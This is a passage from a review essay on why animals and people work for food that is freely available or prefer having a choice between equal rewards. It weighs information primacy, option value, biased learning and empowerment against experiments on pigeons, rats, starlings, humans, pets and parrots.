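These tests do not show that the pigeon would choose to peck 20 times, because it could pick the colour or feeder without doing the extra work again. Zentall cautiously suggests that contrast may contribute to contrafreeloading when the effort is small enough for the added value to outweigh it. He also mentions a simpler possibility, that animals may like small portions of food spaced out over time, which a lever provides, unlike a full dish.

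Contrast doesn't depend on control either. Pigeons also preferred colours that had followed a six-second delay (65.4%) or a failure to get food (66.7%), provided that a signal had predicted the event. They hadn't chosen or caused the delay. In another experiment, pigeons had to either peck or refrain from pecking for the same length of time. They tended to prefer the colour that followed whichever requirement they liked less, and the more they disliked the requirement, the stronger this preference was. Apparently, unpleasant events raised the value of the colour that followed them, and the bird's own work was just one such event.

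Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the original effect. Zentall argues that some of them trained their birds too little, since up to 60 sessions may be necessary, and that one test with a result of about 62% used only four pigeons. Too little training or too few birds could reasonably explain weak or absent effects, but they less easily explain why, in some attempts Mishima reports, the animals avoided the signal that had followed more work.

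### Why a poorer food source is worth checking

Inglis and his colleagues favour *information primacy*, the theory that animals work for food partly to keep their knowledge of food sources up to date. A source that is poor now may unpredictably become the best place to feed, and an animal that never visits it will not find out.

Suppose a bird feeds for 100 minutes a day. Patch A gives 10 seeds a minute and patch B usually gives 4, but on one day in 50 B gives 20 seeds a minute all day, with no outward sign. A bird that always stays at A gets 1,000 seeds a day. Another bird spends the first minute of each day at B. On 49 days it then moves to A and ends the day with 6 fewer seeds than the first bird, or 294 fewer in all. On the remaining day it discovers the change, stays at B and collects 2,000 seeds, 1,000 more than the first bird. Over the 50 days it collects 706 more seeds than the first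 bird.

If B improved only once in 200 days, the bird would lose 1,194 seeds by checking and gain 1,000, so it would do better to ignore B. Checking would also be pointless if B changed from minute to minute, because the bird's knowledge would be out of date before the bird could use it. The same arithmetic explains the effects of hunger and effort. Each check uses more energy when B requires harder work, and a bird close to starving may not be able to spare even 6 seeds.

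The second bird, however, spends only 1% of its time checking. Information primacy explains why an animal would take a few pellets from a lever much better than it explains why the animal would take more than half of its food there. Some of Jensen's rats had already pressed 1,280 times and received one pellet each time, so they had little left to learn about the lever except whether it still worked, which they could find out with an occasional press.

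The theory can also be too flexible. As Bean and colleagues describe, Forkman varied the quality of food patches for gerbils from session to session in 1991 and found less contrafreeloading when the patches were highly variable. He reasoned that information was of little use in such an unpredictable setting. But the same theory could also have explained the gerbils working less when the patches were constant, because they would have had nothing new to learn. To make a real prediction, researchers would have to specify beforehand how often patches change and how long each change lasts, as in the example with the two birds.

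### Rats that worked for poisoned pellets

Inglis and Shepherd (1994), in *Rats Work for Food They Then Reject*, tried to show that rats will work for information even when they don't benefit from the food. Seven wild rats lived in cages with two levers, each connected to its own pellet dispenser. Both dispensers followed a variable-interval schedule averaging 10 seconds. After a week, the researchers filled each rat's preferred dispenser with pellets containing a nonlethal dose of rat poison. They switched back to normal pellets after 12 hours. They repeated this one week and four weeks later.

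The rats quickly began to eat from the safe dispenser instead. During the second half of each 12-hour period, though, they pressed more at the poisoned dispenser, while still refusing its pellets. According to Mishima's figures, the poisoned dispenser accounted for about 65% of presses and 50% of eating in the first test, about 30% and 10% in the second, and about 40% and 10% in the third. The gap between working and eating thus widened from about 15 percentage points in the first test to 30 in the third.

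Inglis and Shepherd suggest that the rats were monitoring a rare and very important event, dangerous food appearing in a normally safe place. This isn't contrafreeloading in the strict sense, because both levers required the same work. The behavior still counts against the idea that the rats just liked producing pellets, since they could have produced as many at the safe lever and eaten them.

The rats may also have returned to that dispenser out of habit as the sickness wore off, since they had preferred it before the poison. They would have lost very little by spending a few seconds checking the other lever, because on a variable-interval schedule a pellet that has become available normally waits until the next press. A more demanding experiment would light a lamp whenever the dispenser held poison. Rats that had learned what the lamp meant would have no need to check while it was on, so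 if they still pressed, habit would be the more likely reason.

### Starlings and hidden food

Bean and colleagues gave starlings a clearer test, modelled on one Forkman had done with gerbils. Eight wild-caught birds could eat turkey crumbs from a dish or dig for the same crumbs in a dish of sand. To reach the sand, they had to pierce a thin plastic sheet. The sheet was transparent for four days, so the birds could see how much food was in the sand, and opaque for another four. Half the birds started with the transparent sheet and half with the opaque one.

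The starlings took most of their food from the free dish when the sheet was transparent, but most of it from the sand when the sheet was opaque. Forkman's gerbils had likewise eaten more hidden food than free food, and more free food than visible food they had to work for.

The starlings had to pierce plastic and dig through sand to get the food in both conditions. A bird that enjoyed digging, or enjoyed getting food by its own effort, should have worked about equally in both. The visible crumbs were, if anything, easier to pick out. Bean and colleagues also checked beforehand that the birds ate equally from the two kinds of covered dish when there was no free food, and that they couldn't smell which of two dishes contained crumbs.

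The equal eating beforehand is a little odd, as Bean and colleagues point out, because birds in search of information should have preferred the opaque dish in training as well. It is also unclear why the birds kept digging through four days of testing when they could have learned what was in the sand within the first day or two. Bean and colleagues suggest that each meal slightly changed the contents of the dish, so there was always something new to find out. But the birds would then have had to notice a change of less than a gram in 450 grams of sand and food.

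A second experiment tested whether the starlings learned anything useful. Twelve other birds had four dishes with differently coloured rims, containing pure crumbs, sand with a quarter crumbs, sand with an eighth crumbs, and sand alone. After three days, the experimenters removed the dish of pure crumbs and filled the other three with only sand, so the birds could choose only from memory. Nine of the twelve went first to the dish that had been second best. In a repeat, nine of eleven did.

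So the birds had learned about the poorer dishes, but they did not seem to need much contrafreeloading to do it. Individual starlings had taken anywhere from none to all of their food from the poorer dishes, and those that took less did not do detectably worse in the memory test. Birds contrafreeloaded less after eight hours without food, yet 9 of 12 still chose the right dish first, compared with 7 of 10 when they had not gone hungry. With so few birds, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Bean and colleagues add that a bird may learn by looking or sifting without eating, which their measurements would not detect. They also say that learning something from a behaviour does not mean the animal does it in order to learn.

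### Wanting to cause food or wanting to know about it

The experiments with covered dishes come closest to separating the two motives, because they changed what the animals could learn without changing what they had to do. Both supported learning as the motive, as does another of Forkman's experiments. He offered gerbils one dish with sand alone, one with 30 seeds in the sand and one with 250, and they ate most from the dish with 30. A wish to cause food doesn't obviously explain this preference, since digging in the dish with 250 seeds also produced food, and more of it. Uncertainty about where the few seeds were might explain it.

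Testing for the other motive requires keeping the information equal and varying whether the animal causes the food to arrive. Singh (1970) tried something like this with rats in two connected chambers, one black and one white. In one chamber, a rat earned pellets by pressing a lever 1, 3 or 11 times. In the other, pellets arrived without any pressing, at the average interval that earning one had taken. The rats alternated between the chambers in training, and once they could move freely between them, they got most of their food by pressing, even when it took 11 presses. Singh found the same preference when the earned food came on a fixed-interval schedule and the free food arrived every 30 seconds.

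This result is the strongest evidence for a drive for control in the contrafreeloading literature. The free food also came in small, spaced portions, so portioning can't explain why the rats preferred to earn theirs. In another of Singh's experiments, five- and six-year-old children also preferred to work. They could get marbles by pressing a lever or by sitting in a chair, and they got 63% of them with the lever.

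But Morgan (1974) used similar chambers, matched fixed and variable schedules in the same way, and found that rats preferred the free food. In a further experiment that equalised the rates of earned and free rewards, the rats showed no consistent preference.

The method may partly explain the disagreement. Mishima points out that these experiments, unlike concurrent chains, did not separate choosing a food source from working and eating there. A rat that must press 11 times has to spend time in the lever chamber whether or not it likes being there. Food that arrives by itself can also encourage a rat to repeat whatever it was doing when the food came, as if its own movements had produced the pellet. Such a rat may behave as though it had control in both chambers, in which case the comparison would not test what Singh intended.

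A better version would use concurrent chains. In one terminal link, the rat's press would deliver a pellet. In the other, a yoked dispenser would deliver pellets at the same times, with the same clicks and lights, whatever the rat did. Windows would show the contents of both dispensers, and a brief signal before each pellet would make its arrival equally predictable in both links. If well-trained rats still chose the lever link more often, they would probably be seeking to cause the food's delivery. If they did so only when the windows were covered, they would more likely be seeking to learn about the food.

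Even then, one kind of information would be hard to equalise. Singh thought that animals might work for food partly to assess their own abilities, and a rat can only find out whether its presses still work by pressing. A rat that presses for this reason wants to know whether it has control, perhaps because control is useful. Neither Singh nor Morgan varied what the rats could see of the food, and Bean and colleagues did not compare food that the starlings dug up with food that arrived by itself. The main evidence that rats want to cause food to arrive is therefore still that Singh's rats preferred earned food, but Morgan's rats preferred free food.

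## Models of why choice could be preferred at equal payoff

An animal that prefers two keys to one when both options give the same food must be responding to something other than the food. Choice may have been useful to the animal or its ancestors in other settings. The animal may have learned to overvalue things it picks itself. It may want information, or it may find control rewarding. Researchers can turn each explanation into a small model, and the models' predictions differ when reward is certain, when the animal has nothing left to learn, and when its actions no longer have reliable effects.

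### Option value

Suppose a bird can eat seeds or insects, and each food is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to it at a given moment, independently of the other. A place with only seeds is worth 0.5 on average. A place with both foods is worth 0.75 on average, because the bird wants neither food only a quarter of the time. The bird eats one meal at either place, but the meal is more often one it wants when it can choose.

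This advantage disappears if the two foods always have the same value. Catania's pigeons got identical food from either key, so a second key had no option value during the experiment. The pigeons could still have carried over a preference from other settings, through either learning or natural selection. Catania and Sagvolden left both possibilities open.

In the simplest model of learning, a bird moves its estimate of a situation's value a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome. After many meals, it would value the sight of one option at about 0.5 and the sight of two at about 0.75. *On the origin of the reward function* describes how conditioning first attaches such a value to something neutral, and how the animal then counts that value as part of the reward when it chooses.

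But the same learning should undo the preference once both sides give equal payoffs. If each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, twenty visits to each side shrink a difference of 0.25 to about 0.03. The pigeons in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* had little chance to renew the preference elsewhere, because they lived alone and earned all or most of their daily food in the box. Three of them still shifted back toward free choice when the yellow key returned. They may have learned much more slowly than in this example, or may not have learned the preference this way.

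Natural selection could produce a preference that does not fade. Suppose a wild bird chooses repeatedly between a feeding place with one food and a place with two. In one out of ten of these choices, the foods vary independently, as in the example, and in the other nine the second food adds nothing. If the bird can't tell which kind of choice it faces, going to the place with two foods gains it 0.025 on average. A bird born valuing the extra option at about that much would do slightly better than an indifferent one, and it would keep this preference in an experimental box, where the extra option gains it nothing. It might also like an option it almost never takes, such as the yellow key, because in the wild an unused option would sometimes become useful.

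The 2005 paper argues that the learned version is also hard to reconcile with a preference that doesn't reliably grow with the number of alternatives. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the model predicts less growth with each added alternative. With one, two, three and four independent foods, the values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.94, so the third food adds only half as much as the second. When the second key produces a difference of about 0.05 in pecking, the third might add 0.025, which an experimenter could easily miss.

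To test whether a preference for choice is learned or inherited, an experimenter could raise two groups of chicks. One group would find the food it wanted more often in places with two options, and the other in places with only one. If chicks learn to value choice, each group should come to prefer the number of options that more often led to the food it wanted. If they inherit the preference, both groups should prefer two options before this experience begins, though the experience might change that preference later.

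### Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

An animal could also prefer choice because it overestimates the reward from choosing. Suppose two keys each deliver food half the time and a bird has tried each once. It remembers each key as worth 1 or 0. If it judges the choice by the better of the two memories, it values the choice at 0.75 on average, by the same arithmetic as before, and a single key at 0.5. Yet it will get food half the time either way.

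Munuera and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, is prone to this mistake because it values a situation by its best option. The error shrinks with practice. If the bird averages everything it has seen, it overestimates the better key by about 0.09 after ten tries of each key and by 0.03 after a hundred. There is no error if both keys always pay.

Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, proposed an error that practice does not remove. They suggest that the brain learns more strongly from unexpectedly good outcomes when they follow a free choice. Suppose that an animal values an option at V, between 0 and 1, and that the option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The animal learns from good outcomes at rate a and from bad ones at rate b:

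- After a reward, V rises by a·(1 − V).
- After no reward, V falls by b·V.

The average change per trial is p·a·(1 − V) − (1 − p)·b·V. The value settles where this is zero, which gives

V = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

If the two rates are equal, V settles at the accurate value, p. With p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, V settles at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. The value of an equally good option that the animal had to take, and learned about without bias, would settle at 0.5.

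The rates affect the settled value only through their ratio. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* found that people had higher learning rates in free choices than when following instructions. Higher rates alone would not inflate the value of choosing, because V still settles at p if a and b rise together.

When reward is certain (p = 1), the formula gives 1 whatever the learning rates are. A temporary preference is still possible, because after five rewards an option learned at a rate of 0.3 has reached 0.83, while one learned at 0.1 has reached only 0.41. After fifty rewards, both are above 0.99. This form of the model therefore can't explain a lasting preference where reward is certain, such as the one Munuera and colleagues found in people. Catania's pigeon experiments are a less clean test because, although each terminal link ended in food, most pecks during a fixed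 interval earn nothing, so a bird that learned from every peck would experience many failures.

Biased learning should have a large effect when rewards come half the time. This prediction fits the 2018 results from college students better than those in *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference*, where most of the pigeons were relatively indifferent.

### The evidence for biased learning in people

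The experiment behind the model compared options people had chosen freely with equally good options they had been made to take. According to Brown University (2014), 80 people learned about Japanese characters whose chances of winning a point ranged from 20% to 80%. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, explain that participants chose freely between pairs from one set of six. On other trials, they saw pairs from a second set and had to take the marked character. To keep the comparison fair, these trials exactly replicated the participant's own free choices, so each character in the first set had a counterpart in the second with the same history of wins and losses.

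When participants later chose between twins, they preferred the one they had freely chosen, but only for the three characters that won more often than they lost. The simple formula instead predicts a larger bias for characters that win less often. With the same learning rates as before, the estimated value of a character that wins 20% of the time settles at 0.43, which is 0.23 too high, while that of a character that wins 80% of the time settles at 0.92, which is 0.12 too high. People rarely choose poor characters, so they may not have had enough experience with them for the bias to develop. Cockburn and colleagues also used a more elaborate model, with separate brain pathways for learning to take an action and learning to refrain from it.

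In their account, the bias is a by-product of how the brain assigns credit. Dopamine strengthens connections in the striatum that led to a reward, but it spreads widely, so the brain has to direct it to the right ones. They propose that a neighbouring region detects when the brain has selected an action and amplifies the dopamine signal at that moment. As a result, the reward raises the value of a chosen option more than it should.

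Genetic evidence offers some support for a link with the striatum. A variant of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how striatal cells respond to dopamine, predicted for which characters the bias was strongest. People with one version preferred their own choices most strongly among characters that won 80% of the time, while the other participants did so among those that won 60%. But Niv and colleagues note that this doesn't show how free choice strengthens learning. People may pay more attention when they decide than when they follow instructions.

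A tendency to repeat past choices can also be mistaken for biased learning. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated learners that treated good and bad outcomes equally but tended to repeat their past choices. They then fitted the simulated choices with a standard model that allows for both repetition and biased learning. The model wrongly indicated biased learning in nearly all of the ten published experiments they simulated. When they applied a stricter test to the real data, some of the reported biases disappeared, but a bias remained across the studies as a whole.

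Repetition could also matter in the experiment with twins. Participants picked good characters more often than poor ones, so a habit of repeating past picks would be strongest for the good characters, where the bias appeared. This would explain the bias only if freely picking a character left a stronger habit than taking one on instruction.

Applying the model to pigeons requires two further steps. Cockburn and colleagues tested whether people like *things they have chosen*, whereas concurrent chains test whether birds like *having a choice*. The model could explain the second preference if the inflated value of the chosen keys spread to the initial-link key that leads to them. It is less clear that a single working key counts as an imposed choice, because no one tells the pigeon to peck it and the bird can always wait. Its brain might therefore amplify the reward there as well.

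### Paying for news that changes nothing

Pigeons will give up a lot of food to find out early whether food is coming. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes the usual experiment. If a bird chooses the left side, 20% of the time it sees a red light, which is always followed by food after 10 seconds. The rest of the time it sees a blue light, which is never followed by food. If it chooses the right side, it sees a green or a yellow light, and either colour is followed by food half the time. The left side therefore gives food on 20% of visits and the right side on 50%. Pigeons often prefer the left, and Anselme (2024) reports in *Differences in paradoxical choice* that animals of every species tested may come to do the same.

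A pigeon that always goes left gets 20 meals in 100 visits instead of 50, but it gets information from the lights about whether food is coming. In information theory, one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The lights on the left carry about 0.72 bits about whether food is coming, and those on the right carry none. Researchers call the preference for the left *non-instrumental* information seeking, because the bird can't use the information to get more food.

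Anselme mentions a simpler explanation. Food always follows red, but follows green and yellow only half the time. A pigeon that is strongly attracted to the best sign of food, and takes little notice of how rarely it appears, would choose the left even if it did not value information.

The news might be useful outside the laboratory. *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* describes a proposal that the preference evolved in settings where an animal could leave after bad news. Suppose a meal takes 10 seconds to get and a bird can leave a bad patch after one second. With the same odds as in the experiment, a bird that always gets news spends an average of 2.8 seconds per patch and eats 4.3 meals a minute, while a bird that gets no news eats 3. But if moving between patches takes more than two seconds, the bird without news eats more.

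Pigeons escape an outcome more often when escaping saves them time. When experimenters gave them a key for this, the pigeons used it 26% of the time if the next trial was 10 seconds away and 80% of the time if it was one second away.

Information seeking could explain a preference for choice if an animal learns more by choosing. The preference should then fade once there is nothing left to learn. Information primacy implies the same about working for food when identical food is free. Catania and Sagvolden's birds preferred free choice even though the colours were equally informative with or without a choice. They might still have learned something by trying different keys, but after enough sessions there should have been little left to learn.

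### Empowerment

A model in which control is itself the reward needs a way to measure control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in 2005, which they called *empowerment*. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that one thing can carry about another. In a situation s, with actions A and next sensor state S′, empowerment is

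E(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ].

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes each action, H(S′) is the uncertainty about what happens next, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action.

Suppose a bird has two keys. The left lights a blue lamp and the right a white one. If the bird pecks each key half the time, the lamp gives 1 bit of information about which key it pecked. If it pecked left 90% of the time, the lamp would give only 0.47 bits. Equal pecking gives the maximum, so the bird's empowerment is 1 bit. If both keys lit the same lamp, its empowerment would be zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state. With perfect control over N distinguishable states, empowerment is log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains.

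Now suppose that the apparatus sometimes swaps the lamps, with probability q. The bird's empowerment becomes

E = 1 + q·log₂ q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q).

This is 0.39 bits when the apparatus swaps the lamps 15% of the time, 0.12 bits at 30%, and zero at 50%, when the key pecked has no effect on which lamp lights.

The measure applies even if the bird doesn't peck the two keys equally. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that the maximum only scores the situation and doesn't describe what the agent will do. Empowerment therefore counts actions that an animal could take but never does, which suits the pigeons that liked having a yellow key they ignored. To turn the measure into a motive, a modeller has to add that the animal seeks situations with high empowerment and say how much food it will give up for each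 bit of empowerment.

The modeller also has to decide which differences between outcomes count. A bird with one working key can peck or not peck, which gives it 1 bit of control over whether food comes. If only food counts, a second key that brings the same food at the same time adds no control. If the bird also distinguishes food earned on the left from food earned on the right, it has three possible outcomes and log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of control. So empowerment predicts a preference for free choice between identical rewards only if the animal cares about something besides the reward. A modeller who adds such differences after seeing the result can make the model fit almost any result.

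Where empowerment makes clearer predictions, the animal evidence is mostly against it. A monkey that can do four tasks in any of 24 orders has up to 4.6 bits of control over the order, and it has none when the computer replays the order it last chose, yet the monkeys barely preferred to choose. Abbott's rats also made no effort to keep a lever that ended shocks. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when empowerment was high, but better performance doesn't show that they sought control for its own sake.

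An animal is also unlikely to calculate empowerment exactly. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", even for machines. Evolution would more plausibly have given animals a rough substitute, such as a liking for situations with several working options. Option value could have favoured the same trait. The two models would then explain the evolution of this liking differently, but an adult pigeon's pecking would not show which explanation was right.

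### Separating the models in people

The 2023 experiments by Munuera and colleagues show how to test these models against one another. The predictions below assume equal rewards on both sides.

| Model | Reward is certain | After long experience | Actions often have the wrong visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned option value | Preference at first | Fades | Little immediate change |
| Inherited liking for options | Preference | Persists | Little change |
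| Biased learning | No lasting preference | Persists if reward is uncertain | Weaker, if people take less credit for those outcomes |
| Information seeking | None once outcomes are known | Fades | Unclear |
| Empowerment | Preference | Persists | Weaker |

During training, participants completed equal numbers of free and forced trials, usually 48 of each, but could not choose between the two kinds. Once they could, they preferred free choice immediately, so Munuera and colleagues could be fairly sure that the preference was not a by-product of learning the payoffs during the test.

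The subjects' preference for choice lasted even when reward was certain, which counts against both biased learning and curiosity as explanations. Choosing even slightly reduced their rewards, because they occasionally picked the wrong picture and were rewarded only 98.9% of the time. In the condition where every picture was rewarded half the time, their preference grew during the test, whereas a wish for information should have faded.

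The second group of participants also estimated how often each picture paid. If they had learned with the learning rates used above, a freely chosen picture that paid 75% of the time would have seemed to pay 90% of the time. Their average estimates for it were between 70% and 73%, and their estimates were about equally accurate for free and forced pictures. These estimates show no sign of the inflation that biased learning predicts, though people might choose based on values they don't report.

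This group took the free option 68% of the time when both options were rewarded equally often, 49% when the forced option was rewarded 85% of the time, and 39% when it was rewarded 95% of the time. Even then, 32 of the 36 participants sometimes chose the free option. But participants did not earn money for each reward on the screen. They got 40 euros, after being told that 10 of these depended on doing every trial correctly, so they may have lost little by giving up a reward. An animal that gives up food in such a test is more clearly making a sacrifice.

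### Risk and a bonus for choosing

The group averages concealed two opposite patterns. As rewards became more certain, one of the free pictures got better and the other got worse. Most participants responded to this by choosing freely more often, but some did so less. Munuera and colleagues explained the difference with a model that values a choice as

β × (best option) + (1 − β) × (worst option).

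An optimist has a β of 1 and considers only the best option. Suppose a more pessimistic person has a β of 0.8 and gets a bonus of 0.1 from choosing. If all pictures pay half the time, free choice is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to this person, and the forced option is worth 0.5. If one free picture always pays and the other never does, free choice is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the person avoids it in favor of a forced option that always pays, which is worth 1, even though they know which free picture to pick.

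The pessimistic model fitted 16 of the 58 participants best, and it may also describe pigeons that avoid a choice with a poor option. With two options and a β of 0.5, the formula gives the average of the two options' values, which is how Sakagami and Makise explained their birds' behaviour. Averaging alone can't explain a small preference for two equally good keys over one, but the model could produce it if a bonus were added.

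Optimism and pessimism were not enough to explain people's preferences. Of the 41 participants who preferred free choice on average, 33 were best described by a model with a bonus for rewards they had chosen. The bonus describes how much someone likes choosing but doesn't explain why. The preference could come from an inherited drive for control, a lifetime in which choice was useful, or something else. Even biased learning is hard to distinguish from a bonus in many tasks. Chambon, Théro and colleagues studied free and forced choices in four experiments (*Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, 2020). Munuera and colleagues report that a model that changed the value of freely chosen outcomes reproduced those results just as well as a model with unequal learning rates did.

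### When choices stop having their usual effect

The third experiment varied control directly. Every picture gave a reward 75% of the time, so nothing participants did affected their chance of reward. They could still control which picture they ended up with, except that the computer swapped it for the other one on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, after free and forced choices alike. After a forced choice, the computer also picked one of the two pictures at random, so participants saw at least as much variety there as when they chose.

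By the formula above, a free choice of picture gave participants 1, 0.39 or 0.12 bits of control. Their preference for free choice fell from 69% to about 67% and then 64% as control decreased, which was not a statistically significant decline. If it had depended only on control and fallen in proportion, it would have dropped to about 57% and then 52%. This is evidence against the simplest version of empowerment, but it is not decisive, because a marker confirmed each key press before any swap, so participants kept full control over something they could see.

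The more often people's picks were swapped, the less likely they were to return to free choice after a forced trial, though they remained as likely to choose freely again after a free one. In free trials where people got the picture they had picked, they were more likely to switch if it wasn't rewarded. After a swap, they mostly repeated their pick whether or not they had been rewarded.

Munuera and colleagues interpret this repetition as an effort to maintain control. It could also mean that people repeat their picks by default and switch away from a picture only when they actually got it and it brought no reward. An unrewarded swap would then give them no reason to give up their original pick. That alone doesn't fully explain why they also stayed with their pick when a swap to the other picture was rewarded, but a default habit of repeating would.

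### What the animal experiments lack

Animal experiments already take some of these precautions. In the 2005 pigeon experiment, birds learned what reward each colour led to before their preference was tested, and other experiments have compared certain with uncertain rewards. But none of the experiments on free choice described above raised the payoff of the forced option step by step until the animals stopped preferring to choose. The pigeon studies that traded choice against key size come closest, but key size is hard to convert into an equivalent amount of food.

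Animal studies have also not tested whether choosing a key inflates its value. The experiment with twin characters would adapt well to pigeons. On some trials, a bird would choose freely between two colours. On others, it would see two new colours, only one of which worked, and these trials would exactly repeat the sequence of its earlier choices and rewards. The experimenter would then offer each freely chosen colour against its twin, the new colour that had taken its place. If the bird preferred the freely chosen colours when rewards had been uncertain, but not after long training with certain rewards, biased learning would be a good explanation.

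The other missing step is to vary control while keeping food equal. Pecks on two keys could light different lamps, with the same chance of food after either, and the apparatus could swap the lamps on half the trials. A bird that values control over the lamps should then prefer free choice less, while one that merely likes having two working keys should not. The effect would be hard to detect because it is small. For the same 80% chance as before of detecting a fall from 52.5% to 50%, each condition would need about 6,300 independent choices. Experimenters would first need to find conditions in which pigeons prefer choice more strongly, perhaps by testing birds that have already eaten, as Catania, de Souza and Ono's remarks on satiation suggest.

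## Whether different species share one inherited drive

Comparing species might show whether a liking for choice is inherited or learned, which is hard to determine from experiments on adult pigeons. If animals with very different lives all want control, they may have inherited the desire from a common ancestor.

### The case for a biological imperative

*Born to choose*, the 2010 review by Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, makes the strongest case for this view. It calls the need for control a "biological imperative for survival" and argues that the desire for it is "not something we acquire through learning, but rather, is innate".

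Leotti and colleagues argue that control helps animals survive. If so, evolution should favour animals that seek choices even when these bring no extra reward, suffer when they lose control, and do both from early in life. The researchers cite evidence for each prediction. They add that choosing engages the striatum and prefrontal cortex, which help process reward and emotion, and they compare the need for control to hunger.

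The review cites only two animal papers, Catania and Sagvolden's on pigeons and Suzuki's on macaques, for the claim that animals prefer having a choice even when it brings no extra reward. Both found this preference, but neither tested where it came from.

Much of the other animal evidence is about restraint and captivity. Restrained rodents have faster heartbeats, release more stress hormone and develop stomach ulcers, even though the restraint doesn't injure them. Among captive animals, wide-ranging species pace more and lose more of their young. These animals have lost exercise and any means of escape as well as choices, and a restrained rat that only wanted to get away would be just as distressed as one that valued choice for its own sake.

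The evidence on early development comes from human infants. Four-month-olds learned that their own action produced a reward. When experimenters broke the connection, the infants became upset, even if the rewards kept coming. Their reaction resembles that of the rats that escaped a replay of their own brain stimulation. But the infants had already had four months to learn that crying often gets results, and the experiment had just taught them to expect a particular result. They could have been upset because that expectation failed, without having an innate desire for control.

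In their review, Leotti and colleagues list whether choosing is rewarding independently of its consequences as a question for future research, though their conclusion comes close to assuming that it is. They also accept that experience can change how much someone wants to exert control. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an animal with no preference for control might have been born with one and lost it. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) similarly describes a "fundamental drive" to influence one's surroundings, and again cites animals' preference for choice as an example.

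### What a shared drive would require

Biologists call a trait conserved when different species have inherited it from a common ancestor. If a drive for control is conserved, related species should show the same behaviour, and similar mechanisms should produce it. Animals should develop it without first learning that control brings rewards. The pattern across species should also fit a single origin better than several separate ones.

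Similar behaviour in birds and mammals doesn't show that they inherited the same drive, because their last common ancestor lived roughly 320 million years ago. A liking for options could have evolved more than once, wherever having a second food source was useful, just as flight evolved separately in birds and bats. Or pigeons and monkeys may have inherited a general ability to learn which situations lead to rewards, but no preference for choice. If having a choice had led to rewards for both, both would come to like it.

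Testing lizards, turtles and crocodiles could help show whether birds and mammals inherited a preference for choice from their common ancestor, because all five groups descend from that ancestor. Suppose birds and mammals preferred choice and the other three groups did not. A single origin in the common ancestor would require one gain and three separate losses, while separate origins in birds and mammals would require only two gains, so separate origins would be the simpler explanation. If all five groups preferred choice, a single origin would be simpler. This count assumes that animals gain and lose traits equally easily, which may be wrong. It also wouldn't show whether the groups inherited the preference or each learned it.

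Mechanisms can differ even when behaviour looks the same. Englund and Cronin note that researchers have reported learned helplessness in species from flies to humans. A fly has no prefrontal cortex, so its reaction to losing control can't depend on the circuit that protects male rats. Mechanisms can also differ within a species. Male and female rats learned to turn the same wheel but relied mainly on different parts of the striatum to do so.

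Researchers also disagree about what a single behaviour means. In a 2025 experiment, *Higher levels of D2R and D3R in the frontal–striatal regions*, rats withdrawn from morphine could get the same sugar water by pressing a lever or drinking from a bottle. The more sugar water a rat earned by pressing, the more compulsive the researchers considered its behaviour. Someone studying animal welfare might see the same pressing as a sign that rats value control.

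### Contrafreeloading in pets and parrots

Researchers have tested contrafreeloading in more species than any other behaviour in this debate. *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021) tested 17 pet cats at home. Each cat got half its food on a tray and half in a plastic puzzle, and had to scoop the puzzle food out with a paw. Three other cats refused to eat from the puzzle in training and didn't take part. In 1971, six laboratory cats had shown no interest in working for food, but the experimenters had kept them underweight, and hunger reduces contrafreeloading. Delgado and colleagues expected most normally fed cats to prefer the puzzle.

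In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) adapted this method for 38 dogs and registered their plan in advance. They hid half of each meal in a snuffle mat, which has fabric strips that a dog searches with its nose, and recorded which feeder the dog approached first.

In *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022) studied eight kea, unusually playful parrots from New Zealand. The birds chose between identical foods in cups with and without lids, and between walnuts with and without shells. Smith and several of her colleagues had earlier given grey parrots the same tasks. In *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offered 12 budgerigars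 grain in open containers, under wood shavings, or under shavings sealed with plastic wrap.

| Animals | Harder food | Measure | Animals that preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | In a puzzle | Share of food eaten | 0 of 17 |
| Dogs | In a snuffle mat | Feeder approached first | 1 of 38 |
| Kea | Under a lid | Cup chosen | 0 of 8 |
| Grey parrots | Under a lid | Cup chosen | 1 of 4 |
| Kea | Walnut in its shell | Nut chosen | 0 of 8 |
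| Grey parrots | Walnut in its shell | Nut chosen | 2 of 5 |
| Budgerigars | Under shavings or plastic wrap | Share of time spent | 6 of 12 |

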